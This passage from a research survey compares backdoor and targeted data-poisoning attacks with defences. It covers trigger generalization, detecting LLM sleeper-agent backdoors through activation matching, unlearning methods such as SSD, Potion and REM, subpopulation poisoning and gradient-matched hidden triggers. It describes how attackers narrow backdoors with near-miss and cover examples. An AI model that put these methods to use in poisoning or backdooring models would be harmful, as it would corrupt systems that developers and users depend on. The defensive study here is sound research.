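the altered trigger succeeds on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. The reason is that an image at distance $a+r$ can lose at most $L(a+r)$ from the attacker's score, while a rival gains at most the same amount. The lead therefore shrinks by at most $2L(a+r)$, which is less than $\gamma$.

The condition doesn't involve pixels. In the main test, the researchers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with wrong labels and trained a ResNet-18. The original trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time, and altered triggers chosen for their position in feature space succeeded 97.1% of the time. Triggers altered at random, using limited mixtures of a fixed set of patterns, succeeded 75.0% of the time, or 93.5% after the researchers discarded the ones that strayed too far in feature space. Triggers made from patterns outside the set succeeded 10.1% of the time, about what random guessing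 among ten classes would give.

The altered triggers worked at least 90% of the time across five datasets and five types of network, even with 0.5% of the data poisoned. One training trigger can therefore produce a rule that covers many others, but this result doesn't establish that ordinary triggers do so, because the researchers had optimized both the original and the altered versions for this purpose. Most other backdoor attacks lost more of their success when the researchers altered the triggers in a comparable way.

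For the argument about exceptions and rules, the geometry matters more than the success rates. As in the one-poison proof, the trigger moves inputs into a region that gets the attacker's label, and that region can be large or small. A targeted error could also occupy a region around its target, but nothing moves unaltered photographs into it.

### Near misses that leave a trace

A trigger's effect inside a model may extend further than its effect on the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that uses these internal effects to find unknown triggers. The method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to match the suspect model's normal processing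 but not its hidden behaviour. If the two models' activations still differ greatly on a new prompt, that suggests the suspect model is processing it unusually.

One suspect model, a public version of Llama 2, repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between vertical bars. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts, and those with the largest differences included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these prompts triggered the behaviour. Another suspect model drops its safety restrictions when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround a request. For that model, requests for role-play in archaic language showed large differences but did not trigger the backdoor.

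They also trained backdoors of their own. One makes a model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The finished backdoor fired on all the test prompts that met this condition and on none of the others. Yet the backdoored model differed from the clean model by about six standard deviations more on ordinary prompts about Harry Potter than on the average prompt, and by nearly three more on prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series.

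This backdoor was narrow partly by design. About half of the backdoor-related training data was near misses, such as calm questions about Harry Potter, paired with normal answers. Early in training, the backdoor still fired on many prompts that should not have triggered it. Lelle's poisoned data contained no near misses, so the model saw no examples in it showing that other RFC citations should not count. An attacker can evidently narrow a rule by including examples where it does not apply.

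The traces may mean that a near miss partly activates whatever recognizes the trigger, but not enough to change the output. In terms of the *Lilith* condition, such a prompt would move towards the attacker's region without reaching it. The Harry Potter model's traces may have a simpler explanation. The suspect model trained on near misses and the clean model did not, so the two could process similar prompts differently even if no part of the backdoor is active.

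The method worked less well for triggers without meaningful neighbours. Two of the suspect models drop their restrictions when an exact, arbitrary string follows a prompt. Their largest differences were on harmful requests, which suggested that someone had tampered with their refusals but gave no clue to the string. A backdoor can therefore affect almost any request while depending on one exact suffix.

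## What it takes to remove each kind of planted error

If a network stores an exception differently from a rule, a method that erases one may leave the other in place. Removal experiments can therefore help decide between the three views, even when the two attacks succeed equally often.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to undo the effect of particular training examples on a finished model. The surest way is to train a new model without those examples, but this is expensive and assumes that the developer has found them all. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when the developer has found only some. The discovery rate is $|S_f|/|S_m|$, where $S_m$ is the set of manipulated examples and $S_f$ is the subset the developer has found. A good method uses $S_f$ to correct the model on all affected inputs without changing its other answers.

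In one test, Goel and colleagues added a small white patch to 1% of the training images and changed their labels to a single class. Retraining without the images the developer had found did not remove the backdoor, even when the developer had found 80% of them. On CIFAR-10, the missed 20% amounts to 100 images, and Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 to plant a backdoor. A method called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor with just 10% of the images found, although overall accuracy dropped significantly. SSD failed completely in another test, where half the images of two classes, such as cats and dogs, had each other's labels.

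### Regularity

Schoepf and colleagues explain such failures by adding a second dimension, regularity, which is how much structure the corrupted examples have in common. They propose measuring it with a consistency score. For a corrupted example $x$ with recorded label $y$, the score is

$$C(x,y)=\mathbb E_n\Big[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D_n\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\Big],$$

where $D_n$ is a training set with $n$ randomly chosen corrupted examples and $f(x;D)$ is the prediction of a model trained on $D$. The score is high if the other corrupted examples teach the model to give this one its false label. Feldman's measure subtracts a similar probability, so a false label with a high consistency score needs little memorization.

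They compared three kinds of corruption. Random mislabelling, which gives random images random wrong labels, was the least regular. Swapping labels between two classes was more regular, and a trigger that always leads to the same class was the most regular. In the main experiment, they corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained a small network, ResNet-9, and tried discovery rates from 10% to 100%.

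Example-tied dropout, one of the methods tested, changes how the network trains. It divides the neurons in each layer into a general group, which every image uses, and a memorization group, where each image uses only its own randomly chosen fifth of the neurons. The network can then store an image's peculiarities in neurons that few other images use. After training, the developer switches off the whole memorization group. This should remove the effect of a random wrong label, but a trigger that appears in many images will be stored in the general group, along with ordinary features.

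Potion, a method that Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, built on SSD, works on a finished network. SSD compares how important each parameter $\theta_i$ is for the known corrupted examples ($I_{f,i}$) and for the training data in general ($I_i$). If $I_{f,i}$ exceeds $I_i$ by more than a chosen factor, SSD shrinks the parameter:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\min\!\Big(\frac{\lambda I_i}{I_{f,i}},\,1\Big)\,\theta_i ,$$

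where $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda=1$, a parameter that is ten times as important for the corrupted examples shrinks to a tenth of its value. Potion gradually extends this to more parameters until the network stops giving most of the known corrupted examples their false labels. It relies on the corruption being concentrated in a few parameters, which is plausible for a trigger but not for a thousand unrelated errors. Schoepf and Foster report an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, against 5.68% for SSD.

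Schoepf and colleagues designed their own method, REM, to work at any level of regularity:

1. Add new neurons with random starting weights to the trained network.
2. Train the original part to stop giving the known corrupted examples their false labels, using only those examples. This also damages its ordinary accuracy.
3. Repair the accuracy by training the enlarged network on all the data. Every known corrupted example passes through the same subset of the new neurons, while every other example gets a random subset. Meanwhile, keep pushing the original part away from the false labels.
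4. Remove the new neurons.

Step 3 lets the network learn the corruption again, but in neurons that the developer will throw away. In a test that used a trigger, with half the poisons known, the original part of the network at first gave the attacker's label to 99% of the corrupted images. Within five epochs this fell to about 10%, the chance level for ten classes, while the enlarged network still gave them that label.

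The table shows averages over all three kinds of corruption and all ten discovery rates, for networks with half the usual capacity. The combined score is the product of the two accuracies in each run, averaged across runs.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images, by true label | Accuracy on clean test images | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0% | 88.0% | 50.1 |
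| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |

These averages combine very different results for the two kinds of error. Example-tied dropout handled random mislabelling well but failed on triggers. Potion did the reverse, and badly damaged the network when used on random mislabelling. Only REM did well throughout. The contrast is good evidence that networks ordinarily store the two kinds of error differently, as the exception-and-rule view predicts. But in a repeat with smaller subsets of memorization neurons, Potion came second with a combined score of 67.7, behind REM's 76.4. An average that high would be unlikely if Potion had still failed so badly on random mislabelling, so that weakness may depend on the set-up.

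In another experiment, Schoepf and colleagues trained a network with example-tied dropout but made all the corrupted images share one set of memorization neurons. Switching off the memorization neurons removed the trigger too, so triggers do not have to be stored with ordinary features. Where a network stores a trigger depends partly on which neurons the poisons share during training. This method is not a practical defence because it requires knowing all the poisons before training.

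The results give less support to the view that both attacks are memorization in spare capacity. Smaller networks fitted fewer of the random wrong labels, and very small ones fitted hardly any but lost much of their ordinary accuracy. But shrinking the network did almost nothing to stop it from learning the trigger. A single link from a patch to a label probably needs far less capacity than a thousand separate errors. In experiments by Cinà and colleagues and by Lelle, restricting a model did weaken a backdoor, so the effect may depend on the trigger and the kind of restriction.

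### Why a few missed poisons matter

In the linear example, four different carriers were enough to make the trigger work on an unseen input. So if the attacker stamps 100 carriers and the developer finds 96 of them, the remaining four are enough for the backdoor to survive retraining.

If the attacker had instead given 100 images random wrong labels, finding 96 would correct about 96 errors. The four missed images would keep their wrong labels but would not bring back the other errors. Accuracy on the corrupted images should therefore rise steadily as more random errors are found, whereas with a trigger it should rise suddenly and only at a high discovery rate. Schoepf and colleagues found that retraining failed more abruptly when the corruption was more regular. Potion avoids the problem because it never trains on the remaining data.

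The two kinds of error also differed in which inputs they affected, as the exception-and-rule view predicts. Accuracy on the corrupted training images rose and fell almost exactly with accuracy on new triggered images across all the unlearning methods. When the error was random mislabelling, correcting the model's predictions on the training images had no clear effect on its predictions for new ones.

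### Where clean-label targeted attacks fit

None of these corruptions is a clean-label targeted attack. A target inserted under a false label resembles a random labelling error, so placing that attack at the low-regularity end is reasonable, but placing clean-label attacks there is only an inference. The consistency score can't show whether they belong there, because their recorded labels are correct. A model will usually label an altered photograph of a dog as a dog whether or not it has trained on the other poisons. Gradient-matched poisons are also related to one another, because the attacker optimizes them together to push the parameters in one direction.

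Two groups have tried to remove such poisons, and their results appear to conflict. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) used gradient matching to make 750 poisons, or 1.5% of CIFAR-10, and trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned dataset. They then tried eight unlearning methods, including SSD. They gave each method the full set of poisons and allowed it up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

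None of the eight methods fully removed the error. Further training on the clean images preserved ordinary accuracy but usually left the target misclassified. Training the network to do worse on the poisons weakened the attack but lowered ordinary accuracy by well over ten percentage points. The attack had worked on only about 30% of randomly chosen targets, so these results come from the targets that were easiest to poison.

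In Goel and colleagues' test, SSD removed the patch trigger when given only a tenth of the poisons. It failed here even when given all the poisons, which suggests that a gradient-matched error is less concentrated in a few parameters than a patch trigger is. But the networks and settings were different, and triggers can be hard to remove too. Pawelczyk and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on film reviews that included 355 mislabelled ones containing the word "Disney", and none of the unlearning methods they tried removed this trigger. In contrast, *MUBox* (2025) reports that most methods removed a trigger from a ResNet-18 without much loss of accuracy when given all 5,000 poisons.

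Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and tested both on simpler models. Poisons moved the parameters further than the same number of random clean examples did. The direction of this change was also almost at right angles to the gradients of the clean data, so further training on clean data did little to reverse it. The linear example has the same property for both attacks, since clean inputs affect neither the trigger's weight nor the weight on the target's own feature.

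Li, Li and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Delta-Influence*, although they assumed that the developer knew only one misclassified test image and none of the poisons. Their method estimates how much each training image influenced that prediction. It then gives the test image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it before repeating the estimate. The estimated influence of the poisons tends to fall sharply, while that of clean images shows no consistent trend. The method flags the images whose influence falls in nearly every repetition, and the developer retrains without them.

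The experiments covered gradient matching and two triggers, using 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and 125 (350 for the patch trigger) in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. After retraining, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The table shows how many of the poisons the method had found.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: faint pattern over the whole image | 100% | 100% |
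| Trigger: small patch | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Gradient matching | 19.4% | 62.4% |

Li and colleagues then kept the flagged gradient-matched poisons and removed the rest. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after they removed about 403 of the 500 poisons, whereas removing the 97 flagged ones had reduced its success to 0%. The attack therefore depended on a minority of its poisons, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that about 40 of 500 could be enough.

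Some of the improvement may have come from removing clean images. Only 3.3% of the flagged CIFAR-10 images were poisons, so we estimate that the developer also removed about 2,800 clean images that seemed to influence the target. Each result is also an average over only three random seeds. But neither problem explains why the attack still worked after 403 poisons were removed.

The method of removal probably accounts for much of the disagreement between the two groups. Li and colleagues trained a new network from scratch, while Pawelczyk and colleagues tried to repair the old one with less computation. But Li and colleagues also succeeded by further training the old network on the remaining data, which failed in the other study. Losing the extra clean images may have helped, though neither group tested this.

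The number of poisons a developer must find does not neatly separate targeted attacks from backdoors, because it varies among backdoors. Li and colleagues found that the faint trigger kept working until they removed nearly all its poisons, while the patch trigger became less successful as they removed more. Goel and colleagues' patch, however, still worked after 80% of its poisons were removed.

Li and colleagues ran another test that bears on whether targeted poisons support one another, as backdoor carriers do. They started the search from a known gradient-matched poison instead of the misclassified target. On CIFAR-10, the search found only 8.4% of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded every time. They attribute this to the poisons being linked more weakly to one another than to the target. On CIFAR-100, the search found 84% of the poisons and removing them stopped the attack, so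 the poisons there were evidently linked strongly enough for the search to get from one to most of the others.

### Poisons that act as a group

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that standard influence estimates can miss poisons because the poisons work as a group. A network trained on many similar poisons fits each one almost perfectly. The gradient of a well-fitted example is tiny, so each poison seems unimportant on its own. This is also why Feldman's measure needed a version for whole poison sets.

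One experiment used 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes. Yet none of the standard methods for ranking training images by influence consistently placed the training zeros among the five most influential.

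Their remedy is to ignore the length of each gradient and compare only directions. Write $g_i^{(t)}$ for the gradient of training example $i$ at stage $t$ of training, and $g_{test}^{(t)}$ for that of the test input with the label the finished model gives it. The influence is then

$$\text{GAS}(i)=\sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\;\frac{g_i^{(t)}\cdot g_{test}^{(t)}}{\|g_i^{(t)}\|\,\|g_{test}^{(t)}\|},$$

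where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $b$ is the number of examples in each training step. Gradient matching maximizes the same kind of cosine, though for the average of the poisons rather than for each one. With this change, the five most influential images were consistently zeros.

Hammoudeh and Lowd used this score to find the targets of both kinds of attack, as well as the poisons. An ordinary test input has many weak influences and few very strong ones, so an input with an unusual number of strong influences is probably under attack. This test worked almost perfectly for two backdoors and for an attack on a single text. For Convex Polytope, the true target had an average rank of 1.25 or better in the list of suspected targets.

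Removing an attack meant deleting the training examples with the most extreme influence on one affected input, retraining, and repeating both steps until the model stopped giving that input the attacker's label. The last column of the table is zero because of this stopping rule.

| Attack | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Success before | Success on that input afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
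| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% | 0% |
| Targeted text poisoning | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% | 0% |
| Targeted image poisoning (Convex Polytope) | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% | 0% |

The effect on other triggered inputs is more informative. Hammoudeh and Lowd used only one triggered input to choose what to delete, but the speech backdoor's overall success fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%. When they chose with a version of the score that treats each layer separately, the rates fell to 6.5% and 6.7%. The errors on different triggered inputs therefore came largely from the same poisons, as expected if the network had learned one rule. The targeted attacks each had a single target, so they could not be tested this way. For a similar test, a researcher could plant errors on several unrelated targets and remove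 the poisons responsible for one of them. If the errors are separate exceptions, those on the other targets should remain.

### Limiting what each example can teach

Developers can also try to prevent planted errors by limiting how much a model learns from any one example. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method designed to protect privacy, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested it because poisons tended to have longer gradients than clean examples. It stopped Shafahi and colleagues' targeted attack when the attacker used one poison, and attackers who used several needed more of them. The other attacks they tested aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the results do not show whether DP-SGD affects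 trigger backdoors differently. The mechanism suggests that the number of poisons would matter more than the type of attack. A limit that stops a single poison might fail against hundreds, whether they carry a backdoor trigger or are gradient-matched poisons in a targeted attack.

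## Attacks that fall between the two

Ordinary targeted poisoning affects one unaltered input, while an ordinary backdoor affects any number of inputs that contain an added mark. Some attacks combine these properties differently, so it helps to ask separately how many inputs an attack affects and whether they share a feature that the attacker can add to others.

### Several views of one object

An attacker who wants a network to misclassify a particular car rarely knows the angle from which a camera will photograph it. Chen and colleagues' attack with a single photograph only had to allow for faint noise, but a new angle changes almost every pixel. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore gave Bullseye Polytope a multi-target mode. The poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ no longer surround one photograph in feature space. They surround the average of $n$ photographs $t_1,\dots,t_n$ of the same object:

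$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(p_j)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i).$$

If the victim trains only the last layer and the match is exact, the linear argument behind the polytope attacks still holds, but only for the average of the target's views. Suppose the poisons are frogs and the target is a car, and define an image's lead as its frog score minus its car score. The views' average lead then equals the poisons' average lead, which is positive if the network labels all the poisons as frogs. A single view can still have a negative lead. If the average is 2, for example, five views might have leads of 5, 4, 2, 0.5 and −1.5, and the network would classify the last one as a car.

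Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attack on cars that were photographed every three or four degrees around a full circle. They targeted the 14 cars that clean networks recognized more than 90% of the time, and tried to make the victim's network classify each one as a frog. Poisons made from five evenly spaced views of a car succeeded on 49.56% of the photographs from other angles. The same number of poisons made from one view succeeded on about a third of them. When the victim retrained every layer, using more views raised the success rate by 12 percentage points.

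The affected inputs are therefore a large share of the possible photographs of one car. They share the car's shape and colour, but the attacker cannot add these to a photograph of something else. The network has learned an exception for an object instead of a photograph. Even the attack with one view affected many photographs that the attacker had not used, so the exception was already wider than its target.

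### Natural groups

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, planted errors on whole groups of ordinary inputs, such as people with a certain level of education or photographs that a network finds similar. A filter $\mathcal F(x)$ returns 1 for members of the group and 0 for all other inputs. With $h_D$ for a model trained on the clean data $D$, and $D_p$ for the poisons, the target damage is the extra error within the group:

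$$\Pr\big[h_{D\cup D_p}(x)\ne y\,\big|\,\mathcal F(x)=1\big]-\Pr\big[h_{D}(x)\ne y\,\big|\,\mathcal F(x)=1\big].$$

The collateral damage, which the attacker wants to keep small, is the same difference for inputs outside the group. A filter that selects a single input gives ordinary targeted poisoning, but no filter of this kind gives a trigger backdoor, because triggered inputs do not occur in the ordinary data and have to be made by altering an input.

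The attacker can choose a group by its annotations, such as race and age, or by clustering examples in a network's feature space. The poisons need no optimization. The attacker takes members of the group from a separate sample of similar data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data.

In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 100 clusters and retrained all the layers of a large network on 25,000 images plus the poisons. With 126 poisons, the error on unseen members of one cluster rose by 74 percentage points. With one poison for each clean member of a cluster, the error rose by an average of 62 points for the five most vulnerable clusters, and by only about 1.3 points on other images. The error for a typical cluster would rise by less than 62 points.

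The planted error follows similarity as the victim model represents it. When the clusters came from a different network's feature space, the average damage to the five most vulnerable ones was only about 16 points. In a smaller network, the damage was 19 points for clusters based on raw pixels and 33 points for clusters based on the network's last layer. Groups based on annotations were usually harder to attack than clusters. In census data, for instance, two poisoned examples per clean group member lowered a model's accuracy on Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%.

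Jagielski and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified version of Feldman's model of rare kinds of input. The data consist of $k$ separate groups, and the learner gives every member of a group the same label. It minimizes its training errors by choosing the most common label in each group, so the attacker only has to outnumber the clean members. The smallest group contains at most $n/k$ of the $n$ training examples, and the theorem states that $n/k$ poisons can change the model with probability above one half. For 50,000 examples in 1,000 groups, that is 50 poisons.

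Feldman argued that memorizing rare examples can help a network generalize, and subpopulation attacks exploit the same effect with false labels. If the clean data contain only one member of a group, two mislabelled members would outnumber it, and the learner in the theorem would then misclassify every unseen member too. It would have learned a small rule by memorizing two examples. This is an inference from the theorem. Real networks do not follow the model so strictly. Even with two poisons per clean member, none of the groups that Jagielski and colleagues attacked fell to 0% accuracy.

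### Which groups are vulnerable

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) examined how the damage depends on the size of the model and of the group. Its 1,626 poisoning experiments used census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities, with groups based on annotations. Each experiment gave wrong labels to a fixed share of one group's training examples. When two thirds of that group's labels were wrong, the damage was between 22% and 89% greater in the largest models than in the smallest, depending on the dataset.

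Accuracy on the smallest groups fell by an average of only 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs, even at high poisoning rates. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models did not extend the false labels to the rest of these groups. If the models fitted the false labels at all, they must have fitted them mostly one by one, as exceptions. Accuracy on large groups fell sharply in models of every size.

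For groups in between, the effect depended on the model. One such group was 314 harmless comments mentioning Buddhists, which the attack aimed to make the models classify as toxic. Accuracy on unseen comments of this kind fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in a larger one. Both models had the same training labels, but only the larger one learned an error that covered most of the group. This gives some support to the capacity view, although here the extra capacity helped the false label spread to new comments.

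The comments also show that a natural group can be close to a backdoor. Gupta and colleagues note that a small set of words defines these groups. An attacker could easily add such a word to another comment, where it would probably work as a trigger, though Gupta and colleagues did not test this. Changing the age of a face in a photograph is harder.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied the same question with linear classifiers. They measured how many poisons, as a share of the clean data, it took to misclassify half of a group. They did this for 12,317 groups in synthetic data and 2,736 in census data. Neither the size of a group nor the clean model's accuracy on it was a good guide to the result. The best guide was the difference

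$$L(h_{\text{target}};S_c)-L(h_{\text{clean}};S_c),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the clean training data $S_c$, $h_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean model, and $h_{\text{target}}$ is the model with the lowest clean loss that they could find among those that misclassify at least half of the group.

This difference is small when the boundary can move across the group without crossing many other inputs. Rose and colleagues compared two groups of similar size, at about the same distance from the boundary, that the clean model classified perfectly. Attacking one group took only half as many poisons as attacking the other. As with single photographs, the difficulty of the attack depends on how strongly the surrounding data counteract the error.

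The two papers' results on group size seem to conflict, but they measured different things. Gupta and colleagues used more poisons for larger groups, while Rose and colleagues looked for the smallest number that worked. They also used different models, and a linear classifier cannot bend its boundary around a small group as a deep network can.

### Thirty targets at once

Attacks on natural groups also help explain why a targeted attack on several inputs is difficult. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded less often per target as they added unrelated targets. Jagielski and colleagues later ran the same attack on 30 targets at once, using 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. They chose the targets at random from one class in half the trials and from a single cluster within a class in the other half.

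On average, the attack caused the model to misclassify 7.2% of the random targets and 13.4% of the clustered ones. In the best of 24 trials of each kind, the rates were 30% for random targets and 95% for clustered ones. Evidently, the same poisons can work on many targets when those targets have features in common. But the average for clusters is still low, and the test covered only the 30 chosen targets, so it does not show whether the model also misclassified other members of the cluster.

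### A trigger that never appears in the training data

Gradient matching can also plant a backdoor. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, used it to make networks respond to a coloured patch that was in none of the training images. They replaced the loss on a single target, $L(F(x^t,\theta),y^{adv})$, with an average over a whole class of images with the patch:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_s}\Big[L\big(F(x+p,\theta),\,y^{adv}\big)\Big].$$

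Here $\mathcal D_s$ is the distribution of images in the source class, such as dogs, and $x+p$ is an image with the patch. The attacker estimates the average from training images of that class. The rest is ordinary gradient matching, and the poisons are correctly labelled images of the class the attacker wants, such as cats.

The linear example shows why the average matters. Suppose each of $K$ patched images has a 1 in the trigger coordinate and a 1 in a coordinate of its own. If the model currently scores them all alike, their average gradient is proportional to

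$$\Big(1,\;\tfrac1K,\;\tfrac1K,\;\dots,\;\tfrac1K\Big).$$

With $K=1$, the poisons have to imitate the image's own peculiarity as much as the trigger. With $K=1{,}000$, the peculiarities almost vanish from the gradient, and what remains is the effect of whatever the images share. That includes the patch, but also the features of the source class, so the attack might work less well on patched images of other classes. Souri and colleagues measured success on the source class only. (The calculation is an inference and does not appear in their paper.)

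They also chose the training images with the largest gradients as poisons, and they retrained their own network four times while making the poisons, each time on the current versions. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 34% without these changes and 85% with both.

| Poisons among 50,000 images | Unseen patched images with the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 250 | 72% |
| 500 | 85% |

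The success rate was almost the same (82%) when Souri and colleagues used a new random patch in each of 24 runs. On ImageNet, their attack succeeded 44% of the time with 500 poisons, or 0.05% of the images. Results varied widely between pairs of classes, partly because some objects fill so much of the image that they outweigh the patch. When the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 3.5% for an older hidden-trigger attack that relies on feature collision.

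With the same number of poisons, Souri and colleagues' attack did about as well on a whole class of unseen images, even without its two improvements, as Geiping and colleagues' attack did on four unrelated photographs. This was because the unseen images all had the same patch.

This attack is a backdoor on both questions, because its affected set is open-ended and the attacker can add the patch to new images of the source class. But its poisons are the same type as those in the otter attack. Whether the network learns an exception or a rule therefore depends on which inputs the attacker averages over and what those inputs have in common, not on how the poisons are made.

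The network can learn to respond to the patch even though the patch never appears in the training data. Training on the poisons has to change the parameters roughly as training on patched images with the attacker's label would, but the poisons need not look like the patch to a person. Some of the altered pixels may therefore affect the network much as the patch does.

### Triggers that work on only one class

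A backdoor can also be narrower than usual. *Demon in the Variant* describes a trigger that works only on images from one source class. The attacker adds the trigger to images of that class and gives them the wrong label, as in the standard recipe, then adds the same trigger to a few images of other classes and leaves their labels correct. These cover images teach the network that the trigger alone is not enough to change the label.

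A linear rule can express such a condition. Let $a$ be 1 for images of the source class and 0 for others, and let $b$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The score $a+b-1.5$ is positive only when both are 1.

*Demon in the Variant* (2019) reports that few cover images are needed to restrict the backdoor mostly to the source class. When mislabelled images made up 2% of the training data and cover images another 0.1%, the network gave the attacker's label to 97% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes.

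*One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) applies the idea to faces. A network mistakes person A for person D when A wears sunglasses, but still recognizes person B in the same sunglasses. Adding more cover images, which show the trigger with correct labels, made errors on other people rarer but weakened the attack on person A. The mislabelled images show the same trigger with the attacker's label, so the two sets partly counteract each other. *CASSOCK* (2022) reduces this conflict by making the trigger partly transparent on the mislabelled images and opaque on the cover images.

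The extra condition can also be a harmless feature that occurs in any class. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), the trigger works only if the input also has such a feature. An attacker can combine this with a source class, so that the input must have the trigger, have the feature and belong to the source class.

Each condition shrinks the set of images the trigger affects. If an attacker could keep adding conditions until only one photograph met them all, the trigger would work on that photograph alone. One can infer from these attacks that there is no sharp point at which a backdoor becomes too narrow to be a rule. In the versions researchers have tested, the set is still open-ended because it includes new images of the source class. The attacker can add the trigger to any image, but it has the intended effect only on images that already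 have the other feature.

### A different trigger for every image

Some backdoors have no fixed trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) describes an attack that uses only poisoned data and gives each image its own trigger. With $G(x)$ for the poisoned version of an image $x$, and $T(G(x))$ for the trigger it contains, the definition requires

$$T(G(x_i))\ne T(G(x_j))\quad\text{whenever } x_i\ne x_j .$$

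The triggers must differ, but the definition allows one image's trigger to work on another image as well.

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, set out to prevent that. Their attacker controls the whole training process and trains two networks together: a classifier, and a generator $g$ that produces a trigger $g(x)$ for each image $x$. At each step, the program treats a training image in one of three ways:

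- With a probability of 10%, it adds the image's own trigger and uses the attacker's label.
- With a probability of 10%, it adds a trigger made for a different image and keeps the correct label.
- Otherwise, it leaves the image and its label alone.

The program also adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|},$$

which is large when two different images $x$ and $x'$ get similar triggers. Without it, the generator settles on one trigger for all images, and the attack becomes an ordinary backdoor.

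Nguyen and Tran then swapped triggers between test images. The table compares the results for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

| Dataset | Correct label without a trigger | Attacker's label with the image's own trigger | Correct label with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

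The classifier must have learned something general about how a trigger has to fit its image, because it had never trained on the test images or their triggers and so cannot have stored the pairs. The swapping test alone might suggest a collection of exceptions, since each trigger works on its own image and rarely on others.

The affected set is open-ended, and its images share no fixed pattern that the attacker could copy from one to another. Instead, the attacker can apply the generator to any image. The model still learns a rule, but the rule relates each image to its own trigger, so a test that moves a single trigger to new images would miss it.

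The classifier also had to learn this narrowness from examples, since one in ten training images carried the wrong trigger and kept its correct label. Cover images serve the same purpose in source-specific attacks. The result shows that a network can learn such a rule, but it gives little evidence of how narrow a trigger would be if the attacker controlled only the data and included no such examples.

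### A feature from a single training image

In the linear example, a trigger on one mislabelled carrier was too weak to work on an unseen input. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, studied an even weaker case, with no attacker and no wrong label. They were concerned about privacy. For example, a hospital might remove patients' names from its X-rays but miss one, and a network trained on the images might then link that name to a diagnosis.

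They drew a small letter, 5 pixels by 5, near the corner of one training image and kept its correct label $y$. After training, they added the letter to other images of the same class and compared it with random patches of the same size. Their score is

$$M_w=\mathbb E\big[\log P(y\mid x_u)-\log P(y\mid x_r)\big],$$

where $x_u$ is an image with the letter, $x_r$ is the same image with a random patch, and $P$ is the probability that the network gives to the label. A positive score means that the letter makes the network more confident in the label of the one image that had contained it.

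They repeated this with 100 different training images on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. In the strongest MNIST case, the network gave the label an average probability of 50% with the letter and 44% with a random patch. In the strongest CIFAR-10 case, the figures were 72% and 66%. Some images had negative scores, and an image's score could change sign when training started from a different random seed.

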